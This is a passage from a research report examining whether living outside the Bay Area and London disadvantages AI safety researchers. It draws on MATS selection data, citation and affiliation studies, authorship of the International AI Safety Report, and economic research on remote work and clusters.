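A value of 0.568 therefore means safety referees were 13.6 percentage points more common among the successful applicants. For example, if 15% of the unsuccessful applicants had a safety referee, 28.6% of the successful ones did. Across all 2,203 applicants, the same formula gives an AUC of about 0.58, so the association was nearly as strong at the final stage as in the whole pool.

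We would expect this result if mentors gave weight to references from people they knew, but also if applicants with such referees had better research records that the earlier scores had only partly captured. MATS ran a further analysis under a heading about what references add to other features, but the model it reports contains only information about references, so it can't separate the two explanations.

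MATS also gives two different counts of empirical applicants at the final stage, 638 on one page and 791 on the page about references, and doesn't explain the difference. If the larger group includes people who had not reached that stage, the earlier stages of selection would account for part of the 0.568.

MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports an AUC of 0.68 at the same stage for the combined score that MATS used to choose finalists, so that score was a much better guide to mentors' choices than a safety referee. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* gives only 0.518 for the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes. Someone living far from a hub can easily take online courses, but a longer list of them seems to do little for an application. A reference from one person who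 has seen the applicant's research may help more, although the intervals for the referee and activity measures overlap slightly.

People anywhere can reapply, and doing so was associated with a similar advantage. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of new ones. MATS describes the gap as much narrower at the final stage, where the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%. The ratio fell from about 2.4 to 1.8, but the difference grew from 9.0 to 11.3 percentage points, even though the two groups of finalists had similar combined scores. Returning applicants may have met mentors the first time or learned to write a better application. People who did badly may also have been less likely to try again.

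### Whether these referees predict good work

Mentors are right to favour people with safety referees if those people also do better research. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* checked this for 86 fellows in the ninth cohort, the only one with records of both referee types and mentor evaluations. On a scale of roughly 1 to 10, mentors gave an average score of 7.65 to the 32 fellows with a safety referee and 7.31 to the 54 without one. MATS considers the difference small and the evidence weak.

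For 59 MATS fellows, application review scores explained 18.3% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, and adding the referee's type did not change that figure. The reviews covered motivation to work on AI safety, and having a safety referee may partly reflect that motivation.

These figures are hard to interpret because they include only fellows who got in. If a trusted reference helped some applicants with weaker records get in, while applicants without one needed exceptional records, the two groups could perform equally well even though references helped predict performance. Mentors may also rate fellows more generously when they know and respect the person who recommended them, which would make fellows with trusted references appear to perform better.

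Little else in an application predicts performance well either. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that the features MATS had recorded explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. MATS summarises this as less than 25%, but that is true only of the first cohort. Selectors may therefore have good reason to rely on someone who has worked with the applicant, but MATS's data don't yet show that doing so helps them choose better fellows.

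### What is missing about place

None of these figures shows whether applicants outside the hubs are less likely to have a safety referee. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers gender and race, and its *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers the number of applicants, their education and whether they were students. Neither analyses where applicants lived.

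As a rough illustration, suppose 20% of applicants in hubs had a safety referee, compared with 8% of those elsewhere, and that having one fully explained the 10.7-point gap in success rates between applicants with and without one. The difference in referees would then make applicants from hubs about 1.3 percentage points more likely to succeed (12% of 10.7). That would be noticeable but far from decisive, since mentors ranked 8.6% of all applicants. The effect could be much larger in hiring, where Teichman's interviewees described trusted references as the dominant signal.

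Distance can also affect selection more directly, because whether someone can take part in MATS remotely depends mainly on the mentor. Many mentors are open to it, especially for people with family obligations. But a mentor who prefers to work in person has a reason to choose someone else, however good the remote applicant's references are.

MATS could use applicants' home cities to compare people who had similar scores and the same type of referee but lived in different places. If those outside the hubs still did worse, something other than references would be putting them at a disadvantage. If the gap disappeared, more remote projects with well-known mentors would be an obvious remedy, and much cheaper than moving everybody to Berkeley.

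## What authorship and citation data show about who is cited and heard

Publication records may show whether people read work from outside the hubs, because researchers who never get a job in a hub can still publish, and anyone can look up their papers and citations without running a survey. The main problem is that a paper names the author's employer, which is often a poor guide to where the author lives.

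### From papers to places

To measure the effect of distance on citations, someone would have to choose a set of papers and use the affiliations on each to assign every author to a city. They could then compare citations between papers of the same age and topic.

Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, did most of this for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, but they assigned papers to countries instead of cities. They took about 70,000 papers from the field's main archive and used software to search the top of each paper for a country or a known university. The software found no country for 14,818 papers, about 21%. The researchers also labelled 1,000 papers by hand, and their labels exactly matched the software's for 845.

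This kind of software can't identify a country from the label "Independent researcher" under an author's name. If the author wrote the paper alone, it is among the 21% with no country. If a co-author works at Oxford, the paper counts as British, wherever the independent researcher lives.

Citation counts are also hard to compare. Rungta and colleagues studied the ten countries that publish the most NLP papers. One to two years after publication, papers from the most cited country averaged about 3.5 more citations than papers from the least cited. After fifteen years, the gap was about 23. Within each of the 13 conferences and journals they studied, the median American paper had more citations than the venue's overall median, and the median Chinese and Indian papers had fewer. Gaps also appeared within topics. In relation extraction, which identifies connections between things mentioned in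 a text, 100 American papers had a median of 10 citations and 81 Chinese papers had a median of 6.

Each of these comparisons holds only one factor constant. Chinese papers in a given venue may be newer on average than American ones, and so have had less time to collect citations. Comparing papers from the same year, venue and topic would address this, but each group would be much smaller. Only about 600 people work in technical AI safety research, so many groups would contain only a handful of papers.

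An affiliation may also affect citations directly, because readers use it to judge unreviewed work. *How Does Author Affiliation Affect Preprint Citation Count?* (Nishioka, Färber and Saier, 2022) found that citations to biology preprints were about twice as unequal across institutions as citations to the published versions of the same papers.

### Why remote employees look like Londoners

If a researcher lives in Lisbon and works from home for a London non-profit, her papers carry the non-profit's London address. A study based on affiliations would therefore count her as a London researcher and credit her citations to the hub.

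Mistakes like this are another form of selection on the outcome, and they can bias the comparison against remote researchers. People with good records are more likely to get jobs at well-known employers, many of which are in hubs. The most successful remote researchers therefore tend to be counted in the hub group, which leaves only those without such an employer to represent researchers outside the hubs.

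A study that uses affiliations to identify remote researchers can overstate how far their citations fall below those of hub residents, as a made-up example shows. Suppose hub residents have an average citation score of 1.2, where 1 is the average for papers of the same year and topic. Of 100 remote researchers, 60 work for hub employers and also average 1.2, while the other 40 average 0.8. The 100 together average 1.04, which is 0.16 below the hub residents. The study would count only the 40 as remote and report a gap of 0.4, two and a half times the true one.

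The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts research articles by country, based on the organisation that each author lists. ETO's *Documentation* gives the example of a professor who publishes at the University of Texas and then moves to Tokyo. Her earlier articles still count for the United States, and her later ones count for Japan. In principle, a series of papers could therefore show when someone moved to a hub. But the listed organisation also changes when a researcher changes employer without moving house, as may have happened when three interpretability researchers left Apollo Research for Goodfire.

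Authors with more than one affiliation can appear to be in two places. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, both list Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Kasirzadeh also lists Google DeepMind in London. Other authors may give their own city. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, put Belo Horizonte, Brazil, next to Silva's organisation, Black in AI Safety & Ethics, whose fellowship supported the work. Silva could live there, but a program that looks up each organisation's address might ignore the city given in the paper.

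Affiliations also go missing from the databases. After OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, released a new version in November 2025, users noticed that fewer records had affiliations, according to SUB Göttingen's *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*. OpenAlex later restored the institutions for about 20 million works, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). In the meantime, anyone who treated a blank affiliation as a sign of independence would have greatly overcounted independent researchers.

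### What recent collections of papers leave out

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in AI safety research since 2015. All three were at the University of Zagreb, far from either hub, but they examined the field's topics and gaps, and most later studies of the field also focus more on subject matter than on place.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied collaboration in 6,442 papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination. The papers came from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. More than four in five collaborations stayed within one field. Of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, 58% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people.

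Researchers who connect AI safety and AI ethics could have a lot of influence over which ideas reach the other field. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% of authors still carried 52.9% of the shortest chains, so a few prolific authors would connect almost any two groups in this network. The analysis sorts authors by field and doesn't record where they live, so it can't show whether the connectors are in hubs, though there are only about 46 of them and someone could ask them.

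Many newcomers are missing from this network because Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and dropped the 78% of the 20,690 authors who had only one paper in the collection. A SPAR mentee who had published a single conference paper, for example, would have been dropped.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. It divides credit for each paper and its citations among institutions in proportion to their share of its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI gets half the credit. This is fairer than giving every institution full credit, because some papers have dozens of authors.

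However, Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to one institution, giving priority to the eleven in their study. Tek Raj Chhetri, who co-wrote a 2026 paper on AI bias, lists both a research centre in Nepal and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of the eleven. Under this rule, MIT would get all of Chhetri's credit. A researcher not affiliated with any of the eleven would appear only if they had a co-author at one.

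Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. For generative AI research more broadly, the five companies averaged about 78 citations per paper and the universities about 22. This comparison can't show whether living in a hub raises citations. Four of the five companies have their headquarters in the Bay Area or London, and four of the six universities are elsewhere, but the companies also have more money, more computing power and famous products, all of which could attract citations in any city.

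The treatment of blog posts also favours the companies. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected them from the company's website. They also counted research blog posts by Anthropic and OpenAI as research, but did not include independent researchers' forum posts, even those widely read in the field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a broader method to gather their 1,780 safety papers. They started with an existing collection of peer-reviewed work, then added papers and preprints from 35 research labs and from individual authors identified in earlier surveys. The labs include EleutherAI and Apart Research, which work mostly online, so the final set probably includes work by a fair number of remote researchers. An unaffiliated author whom the surveys missed would generally need a peer-reviewed paper to be included.

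This does little harm to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, which compares the problems that safety and ethics researchers work on. But it would be a serious flaw in a study of who gets noticed, since the collection includes some independent researchers only because earlier authors had noticed them.

### Citations by country and city

None of these collections counts papers by city. The most detailed count by country is ETO's *AI safety*, which covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. ETO also gives figures for a smaller set of articles that it doesn't label on the page. The set's size fits ETO's standard definition of top-cited work, which is the 10% of articles from each year with the most citations. If citations were unrelated to country, about a tenth of each country's articles would be in the set.

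| Country | Articles | Average citations | Top-cited articles | Top-cited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 13.0 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 39.8 | 209 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 50.9 | 230 | 19.4% |

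Neither Australia nor Canada contains either hub, but Australia does best on both measures and Canada does slightly better than the United Kingdom. The figures provide little evidence that having a hub raises a country's citations. They are a very indirect test, though, because most British and American authors don't live in London or the Bay Area either.

ETO's definition of AI safety is also much broader than the one used here. *Still a drop in the bucket* says that ETO tried to include everything in the vicinity of AI safety, and that its model for identifying articles sometimes makes mistakes. The American share implies a total of about 56,000 articles, far more than a field of around 1,100 people could have written in six years, so most of the authors have probably never considered moving to Berkeley.

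Five American universities among the ten organisations with the most articles allow a rough comparison between cities. Articles from Stanford and Berkeley, in the Bay Area, average 77.5 citations, while those from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Georgia Tech, elsewhere in the country, average 75.9. The top-cited shares are also close, at 21% for the two Bay Area universities and 19% for Carnegie Mellon and MIT combined.

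For academics at leading universities, being near the Bay Area's safety community seems to make little difference to citations. Joint papers count for both groups, which would hide part of any difference. The result is also weak evidence about researchers without a university affiliation, since all five universities provide colleagues, students and a famous name.

ETO's figures have also changed a lot between editions. *The state of global AI safety research* reported that American authors had contributed to 58% of top-cited articles. The figure was 44% in the next edition and now appears to be 30%. Other countries may have caught up, but each edition covers different years. ETO includes articles without affiliations in the worldwide total but can't credit them to a country, so a rise in missing affiliations would lower the American share even if nothing else changed.

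### Work from Africa, India and Latin America

Researchers outside the richest countries complain that their work receives too little attention. This could mean that little of their work gets published, or that other researchers ignore the work that is published. The available authorship and citation counts can partly distinguish between these explanations.

In the neighbouring field of AI bias, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, found that 48.7% of 692 papers had a first author at an American institution. Authors in India contributed to 25 papers (3.6%). Shrestha and colleagues describe South Asia, Africa and Latin America as substantially underrepresented, and worry that methods for reducing bias that are developed and tested in a few countries won't work well elsewhere.

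India publishes much more on AI safety as ETO defines it. It ranks fifth by number of articles, but only 4.3% of them are top-cited, less than a third of the American rate. India's annual output grew by 1,481% over the period, so many of its articles are recent, which explains part of the gap in average citations. The articles' age can't explain much of the gap in top-cited shares, because ETO compares articles with others from the same year.

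Indian papers may be cited less because they cover less popular topics or are weaker on average. In NLP, they had fewer citations than other papers in the same venues, so publishing in less prominent venues doesn't fully explain the gap there. Rungta and colleagues also found that authors in each of the ten leading countries cited papers from their own country more than those from any other. Researchers in a country with many others in their field therefore start with a large audience at home.

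Papers from countries that publish little can still be cited often, though. Shrestha and colleagues found no significant correlation between how many AI bias papers a country produced and how often those papers were cited. The median was 21 citations for Canada, 19 for Austria and 17 for Spain, compared with 13 for the United States. Canada, Austria and Spain are all rich countries, so these figures don't rule out that work from poorer countries is neglected.

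The first problem for Africa and Latin America is that few of their papers appear in the counts. No country in either region is in ETO's top ten, so none had more articles than Japan, which ranked tenth with 931. Africa, South America and South-East Asia together produced 3.7% of NLP papers, compared with 65% from North America and Western Europe. Both counts leave out work published only in languages other than English, so a Brazilian study published only in Portuguese would be missing even if it were excellent and widely read in Brazil.

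Regional work is difficult to identify from affiliations, even when it is written in English. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has 25 authors, most of them at African organisations, but four list universities in Britain or Luxembourg. Under ETO's rule, the paper would also count for those countries. The author list doesn't show whether any of the four live in Africa.

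Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers by their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 on AI safety, 8 mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. This is evidence that safety researchers rarely discuss the harms Silva and Oduro are concerned about, but not that they ignore African authors, because a paper's topic doesn't show where its author lives. A researcher in Nairobi might work on interpretability, for example.

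### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

Writing a major report is a more direct sign of being heard than being cited is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to give policymakers a shared account of the evidence. The writers had full discretion over its content.

The report lists 24 people under "Writing Group" and another nine as lead writers, chapter leads or core writers. The count below includes each of these 33 people once, in the city where the organisation printed next to their name has its main office. It excludes the chair, Yoshua Bengio, whose affiliations are in Montreal.

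| Main office of the listed organisation | Writing Group | All writers |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | 2 | 3 |
| London | 5 | 5 |
| Elsewhere | 13 | 20 |
| Hard to place | 3 | 3 |
| None (listed as independent) | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 33 |

The Bay Area writers are at Stanford and Berkeley, and the London writers are at Apollo Research, the Alan Turing Institute, Demos, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Advanced Research + Invention Agency. The three who are hard to place are at Epoch AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Telic Research. Even if these three and both independent writers lived in hubs, 20 of the 33 (61%) would still have an affiliation outside the hubs, at institutions such as Oxford, Toronto, Maastricht and Iowa State University.

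This count is based on affiliations rather than where people live, so the true number of writers in hubs could be higher or lower. Kasirzadeh is one of the 20 because the report lists her only under Carnegie Mellon. If it had used the Google DeepMind affiliation from her paper with Gyevnár, she would have counted as a Londoner. Some people listed under London organisations may work remotely.

The count suggests that people can help write the field's most official document without a job in either hub. Comparing their chances with those of people in the hubs would also require knowing how many suitable candidates lived in each place. None of the 33 lists a frontier AI company as an affiliation, perhaps because the writing team is supposed to be independent. This probably reduces the Bay Area's share, since many safety researchers there work at such companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind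 appear among the reviewers.

Lacking an institution may be a bigger obstacle than living outside a hub, since 31 of the 33 writers list an organisation. The exceptions are Girish Sastry and Stephen Clare, who was one of the two lead writers. The report doesn't list where either of them lives. There are no figures on how many qualified independent researchers there are, so two out of 33 could be a fair share or a small one.

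The contributor lists are also relevant to the complaint about regional work. None of the 28 writers whose organisation's location can be identified lists one in Africa, India or Latin America. These regions are better represented among the people who commented on drafts. Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda all nominated members of the expert advisory panel, and two of the 24 senior advisers are at universities in Brazil and Chile. The reviewers included the Equiano Institute and Qhala, two organisations whose members co-wrote Segun and colleagues' paper.

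Researchers from these regions were heard, mostly as reviewers. Reviewers can have real influence, but they had less control over what the report said than the writers, who decided which comments to accept. Comparing the drafts with the reviewers' comments would show how much the reviewers changed.

Counting mentors at selective fellowships would similarly measure influence over newcomers, but the count would be more useful if organisers asked mentors where they lived. Forum readership could be especially informative about independent researchers, because people can find and read a post whether or not its author has an employer. Comparing posts on the same topic from the same month would still require knowing each author's city.

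## What studies of distance in other work have found

Economists have studied distance in other occupations with methods that nobody has yet applied to AI safety careers. In some studies, a company decided at random who would work at home. Others used an event outside the workers' control, such as the pandemic or a hurricane, that suddenly changed how close people were to their colleagues. These methods can separate the effect of place from the effect of ability, which surveys of AI safety fellows can't do. But the results may not apply to AI safety researchers, because the people studied answered phones, maintained a shopping website, filed patents or wrote about political science.

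### Promotion for people who work at home

The clearest evidence that working away from the office can hold back a career comes from a trial at a Shanghai call centre run by Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency with 16,000 employees, described in *Does Working from Home Work?* (Bloom, Liang and colleagues, 2014). Ctrip asked 996 staff whether they wanted to work at home four days a week. About half said yes, and 249 of them qualified by having at least six months' service, broadband and a private room. Those with even-numbered birthdays then worked at home for nine months, while those with odd-numbered birthdays stayed in the office. Both groups used the same equipment and took calls from the same queue under the same pay system.

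In a study of call-center workers by Bloom and colleagues, those who worked from home performed 13% better. Most of the gain came from taking fewer breaks and sick days, and the rest from handling more calls per minute. The quality of their work didn't suffer, and they were half as likely to quit. But their promotion rate was about 50% lower than that of office workers with equal performance.

Home workers as a group were presumably promoted at more than half the rate of office workers, because they performed better on average, which should have helped them. The number of promotions must also have been small. If 15% of about 125 office workers were promoted, for example, halving the rate would mean roughly 9 promotions instead of 19, a difference that chance could almost explain.

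Managers may have overlooked people they rarely saw. Home workers may also have had less chance to learn how to lead a team, or may have turned down posts that would have brought them back to the office.

Bloom and colleagues limit their performance results to similar jobs but think the promotion result applies more widely. A call centre can measure its staff by the minute, and the home workers still lost out on promotions. Research is much harder to measure, so research managers rely more on impressions, which could make the penalty larger. But researchers can also publish, and an employer can read a paper without having met its author.

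The penalty may disappear when people spend most of the week in the office. Ctrip, by then called Trip.com, took part in a second trial in 2021 and 2022. It lasted six months and involved 1,612 employees (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024, *The Impact of Hybrid Working on Employee Retention and Performance*). The hybrid group worked at home two days a week, according to Stanford University's *Hybrid work is a win-win-win for companies, workers* (2024). Resignations fell by a third, and performance reviews and promotion rates were no worse. Promotions still didn't differ significantly over the following two years (British Psychological Society, *Hybrid workers are more satisfied, quit less than onsite workers*). In an earlier draft, Bloom, Han and Liang also reported that lines of code rose by 8%.

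The lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a small penalty. If the two groups were equal in size and about a fifth of each won promotion, the trial could easily have missed a difference of less than 4 percentage points, but it would probably have detected a fall from 20% to 10%. Working from home two days a week therefore seems to have hurt people's chances of promotion much less than four days a week did in the call centre, although the jobs were different too.

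As in the Trip.com trial, OpenAI's safety researchers are asked to come in three days a week, so the trial's result is relevant to them. But someone on that schedule has to live within commuting distance of the office. Ctrip's home workers came in one day a week, which is closer to Anthropic's minimum of about five days a month. Neither trial included people who saw their colleagues only twice a year.

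When the first trial ended, Ctrip let everyone choose where to work. Two-thirds of the office group, all of whom had originally volunteered to work at home, chose to stay in the office, often because they worried about loneliness. Half of the home workers returned to the office, especially those who had performed badly at home or missed being around other people. The performance advantage of working at home then rose from 13% to 22%, because those who stayed at home were the people it suited. A researcher who lives far from any suitable office can't switch to office work if working at home doesn't suit them.

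James Liang, a co-founder of Ctrip, is an author of both studies. He had a stake in how home working turned out, though random assignment leaves less room for that to influence the results. Both trials also took place at one company.

### Feedback from colleagues nearby

Newcomers may care more about learning from their colleagues than about promotion. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied this kind of learning at a large American online retailer. Engineers there must have colleagues review their code before it goes live, and the reviewers' written comments record who helped whom. Between August 2019 and December 2020, 1,055 engineers received 174,014 comments on 29,809 changes to the company's main code.

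Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one headquarters building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers on the teams that sat together received 1.92 (23.9%) more comments on each change. Those teams may have attracted more talkative engineers, but if that explained the difference, it should have remained after the offices closed in 2020 and everyone worked from home. Instead, it shrank by 1.47 comments, to about 0.45.

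Emanuel and colleagues attribute 1.47 comments per change, or 18.3%, to sitting together. They used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the gap between two groups after an event from the gap before it. The lost comments were disproportionately those a machine-learning algorithm predicted to be helpful and well reasoned. New hires and young engineers lost the most feedback. Women were more affected than men, partly because they asked fewer colleagues for help when they couldn't ask in person.

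The company later asked staff to return to the office three days a week, which allowed a second test. Engineers whose teammates were all in one building improved more than those whose teammates were elsewhere. They became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug, compared with an average of 3.5%. They also became 2.2 points less likely to add files that someone deleted within six months, compared with an average of 15%. Younger and newer engineers gained about twice as much as the average engineer. Staff came in only 1.9 days a week on average, so the gains didn't require full-time attendance.

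The company had not assigned engineers to teams at random. The method assumes that the gap in feedback would have stayed the same without the closure. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, teams that had always sat together took longer to learn how to work online. This explanation is less convincing because code improved after the opposite change, the return to the office.

Being a ten-minute walk from colleagues reduced feedback as much as being several states away. If the same is true in AI safety, moving to a hub does little for day-to-day feedback unless the researcher also sits with their collaborators. An independent researcher in Berkeley might get no more comments on a draft than one in Warsaw. Someone in a company's Singapore office might lose no feedback if the rest of the team is there too.

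The study also gives employers a reason to refuse remote work, even to excellent candidates. When a new hire in another location joined a team that sat together, the original teammates gave each other much less feedback, although they still shared an office. The company's teams tended to hold a whole meeting online if one person couldn't attend in person. A remote employee can therefore disadvantage colleagues in ways that don't show up in the employee's own work.

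Experienced engineers who sat near their teammates wrote less code because they spent more time helping others. A senior AI safety researcher who never moves to a hub might likewise get more of their own work done, but junior colleagues would get less help. Researchers who need that help have more reason to move.

The benefits of sitting together seem to last. Engineers who had spent longer on teams that sat together still wrote better code after everyone went remote, and were more likely to leave for better jobs while the offices were closed. In a 2023 version of the paper, Emanuel and colleagues reported that sitting near colleagues slowed pay rises at first but increased them in the long run. Someone who spends a year or two in a hub office early in their career could therefore keep benefiting after returning home, though it is unclear whether a three-month fellowship is long enough.

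The retailer hired older engineers when its offices closed and younger ones again when they reopened. Emanuel and colleagues looked for the same pattern nationally and estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. This estimate is less secure than the results from the retailer because it compares jobs that people can do remotely with jobs they can't, which differ in many other ways.

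Much empirical AI safety research involves writing code, so these engineers resemble AI safety researchers more closely than call-centre staff do. But code review is unusually well suited to written feedback, and every engineer at the retailer was guaranteed some feedback, while an independent researcher may have no reviewer. The data also end in mid-2024, and AI tools can now provide some of the feedback that used to come from a colleague.

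### Whether large clusters make people more productive

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, used data on 109,846 American inventors to study whether people invent more when many others in their field live nearby. An AI safety researcher considering a move to Berkeley faces a very similar question. Moretti concluded that inventors who move to a city with a large cluster produce more and better patents.

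His main estimate was an elasticity of 0.0676, which relates the size of a cluster to the number of patents each inventor produces:

ratio of patents per inventor = (ratio of cluster sizes)^0.0676

Doubling the size of a cluster would give each inventor an estimated 4.8% more patents, and making it ten times as large would give them 17% more, which is a modest effect even if the estimate is right.

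Moretti's evidence that clusters cause this difference has not held up. In a comment accepted by the *American Economic Review*, Wiebe (2026) found serious mistakes in both of the paper's tests meant to establish cause and effect.

Moretti tested whether large clusters help inventors by tracking their patenting for several years before and after a move. If large clusters help, patenting should rise after the move, and rise more for people whose new cluster is much larger than their old one. If inventors who are already improving tend to choose large clusters, the rise should begin before they move. But Moretti's calculation didn't use the change in cluster size that came from moving, and when Wiebe corrected this, he found no effect.

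The other test was supposed to rule out local causes, such as a subsidy that attracts inventors and also pays for more inventions. Moretti used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to predict the size of each cluster. Because of a coding error, the data weren't sorted by city, so the program sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's. After Wiebe fixed the error, the result was no longer statistically significant.

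Wiebe also reversed the finding about quality. In an appendix to his comment, he estimates that doubling a cluster's size goes with about 5% fewer citations per patent. Moretti had analysed the logarithm of citations, which is undefined for a patent with none, so he had added 0.00001 to every count. On the resulting scale, the step from zero citations to one is about five times as large as the step from one to ten. Larger clusters produced more patents with at least one citation, and the added constant gave that advantage a great deal of weight.

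Clusters may still have an effect despite these corrections. Wiebe points out that some moves in the data may be wrong, which would make a real effect harder to detect. If a third of the recorded moves never happened, a true gain of 6% would look like about 4%. In his blog post *Moretti replication published in AER*, he advises readers not to change their views much because of the original paper. He began checking it when Coefficient Giving hired him to extend it for its work on housing policy.

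A newer study suggests that people do benefit when talented inventors move to their area. Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, used American patent data from 1977 to 2009, when the most productive 5% of inventors made 9,178 moves between local labour markets. A booming city attracts top inventors and would produce more patents anyway, so comparing cities would be misleading. Murata and Nakajima instead used differences in state income tax to predict where top inventors would move. For example, a tax rise in New Jersey might lead an inventor to move to Texas regardless of how inventive Texans are.

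They estimate that one additional top inventor raises patenting by local inventors by 6%. The gain is 4% for those who had never worked with the newcomer or for the same organisation. If this is right, living in the same area can help people who don't share an office. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result about the ten-minute walk, because ideas can spread through friends, talks and job changes even when detailed feedback doesn't.

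The 6% figure is hard to apply to a hub. In the average area it would mean about 5 extra patents a year, but around Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, it would mean about 260. One newcomer is unlikely to have that much effect. The estimate also describes a newcomer's effect on people who already live in the area, so it doesn't show how much the newcomer will gain.

### Remote teams and new ideas

Many remote researchers work with people in the hubs, so the performance of long-distance teams matters too. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*. Compared with teams working on the same site, teams whose members worked in different places made fewer discoveries that opened up a new direction instead of building on existing work.

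Wu told Katherine Wright of *Physics Magazine* that scientists who collaborate remotely contribute technical advances more often than disruptive ones. He argued that young researchers should be able to move freely between countries, because people who want to do fundamentally new work can't rely on digital technology alone.

His advice assumes that distance causes the difference, but nobody assigned these scientists to teams at random, and Scimex's *Eureka moments could be less likely if scientists aren't in the room* describes the result only as an association. People often look for a distant collaborator because they need a particular skill or piece of equipment, and they are more likely to do this when they already know what they want to do. Such projects might produce few breakthroughs even if everyone worked in the same building.

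The study also looks at whether collaborators are together, not whether they are in a hub. Four AI safety researchers who share an office in Warsaw would count as an on-site team, while a Berkeley researcher working with someone in London would count as part of a remote one. If distance does reduce breakthroughs, researchers outside the hubs could avoid much of the problem by finding collaborators in their own city. That is harder in a field as small as AI safety than in one with thousands of people in every large country.

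The finding of fewer breakthroughs may be more discouraging for someone trying to start a new research agenda than for someone improving an existing method for testing AI models. Improving a method can be valuable without changing the field's direction.

### Conferences, countries and citations

A short visit can help a paper find readers. Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting after authors had already planned to present their papers. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) uses this rare chance to study what happens to papers that lose their audience for reasons unrelated to quality.

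In a difference-in-differences analysis of 29,142 papers, de Leon and McQuillin estimated that presenting a paper at the conference they studied raised its chance of being cited within four years by 5 percentage points. In an accepted manuscript of the study, they interpret their findings as evidence that brief face-to-face contact is valuable.

An early version found that papers gained 17 to 26 downloads in the 15 months after a presentation, according to Times Higher Education's *Tempest-tossed data show conferences' impact*. Newcomers and authors from less prestigious institutions gained the most, so conferences reduced inequality between institutions. This is encouraging for researchers outside the hubs, who are less likely to have a well-known colleague to recommend their work. But downloads are a weak measure of influence, since many people download papers they never read.

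The study's main weakness is that it depends on one cancelled meeting in one discipline. Political scientists may also rely more on conferences than AI safety researchers do, since AI safety researchers post much of their work online as soon as it is finished. And receiving a citation is weak evidence of influence, because a paper can go from none to one without noticeably affecting its field.

For someone deciding whether to move, the result is stronger evidence for visiting than for relocating. A researcher in Warsaw can present at a conference and be home within a week. The result doesn't show that longer visits bring proportionally larger benefits, because people may meet few new readers after the first few days.

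Another problem is that readers may favour work from certain countries. Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022), in *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries doing similar research*, compared citations with the wording of the papers. If papers from two countries have similar content, we would expect researchers to cite them at similar rates. A country counts as over-cited if its papers attract more citations than their content predicts.

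Times Higher Education's *Citation bias unfairly rewards US and UK science* describes an analysis of nearly 20 million papers in 150 fields, published from 1980 to 2012. The United States, the United Kingdom and China were among the over-cited countries, and the gap between over-cited and under-cited countries grew over the period.

Unlike a simple count by country, this method accounts for differences in topic. But two papers that use similar words can differ greatly in quality. One might have a larger experiment, or have reached the same result a year earlier. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for better work.

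China's citation record also shows that distance can't be the whole explanation. Physics World's *Citations in science are biased towards handful of nations* reports that China was under-cited in the 1980s and 1990s and over-cited by the 2000s, though its distance from the United States stayed the same. Better research, a stronger reputation and a growing number of Chinese scientists who could cite one another are more likely reasons for the change.

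Gomez and colleagues' results concern countries, so they don't show whether a researcher in Leeds is at a disadvantage compared with one in London. They are more relevant to researchers in countries with few scientists in their field. If readers respond to the country listed on a paper, an affiliation with a British or American organisation might help such a researcher get noticed without moving.

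### How well these cases match AI safety careers

The studies measure several different kinds of distance, and few match the position of a researcher who never moves to a hub.

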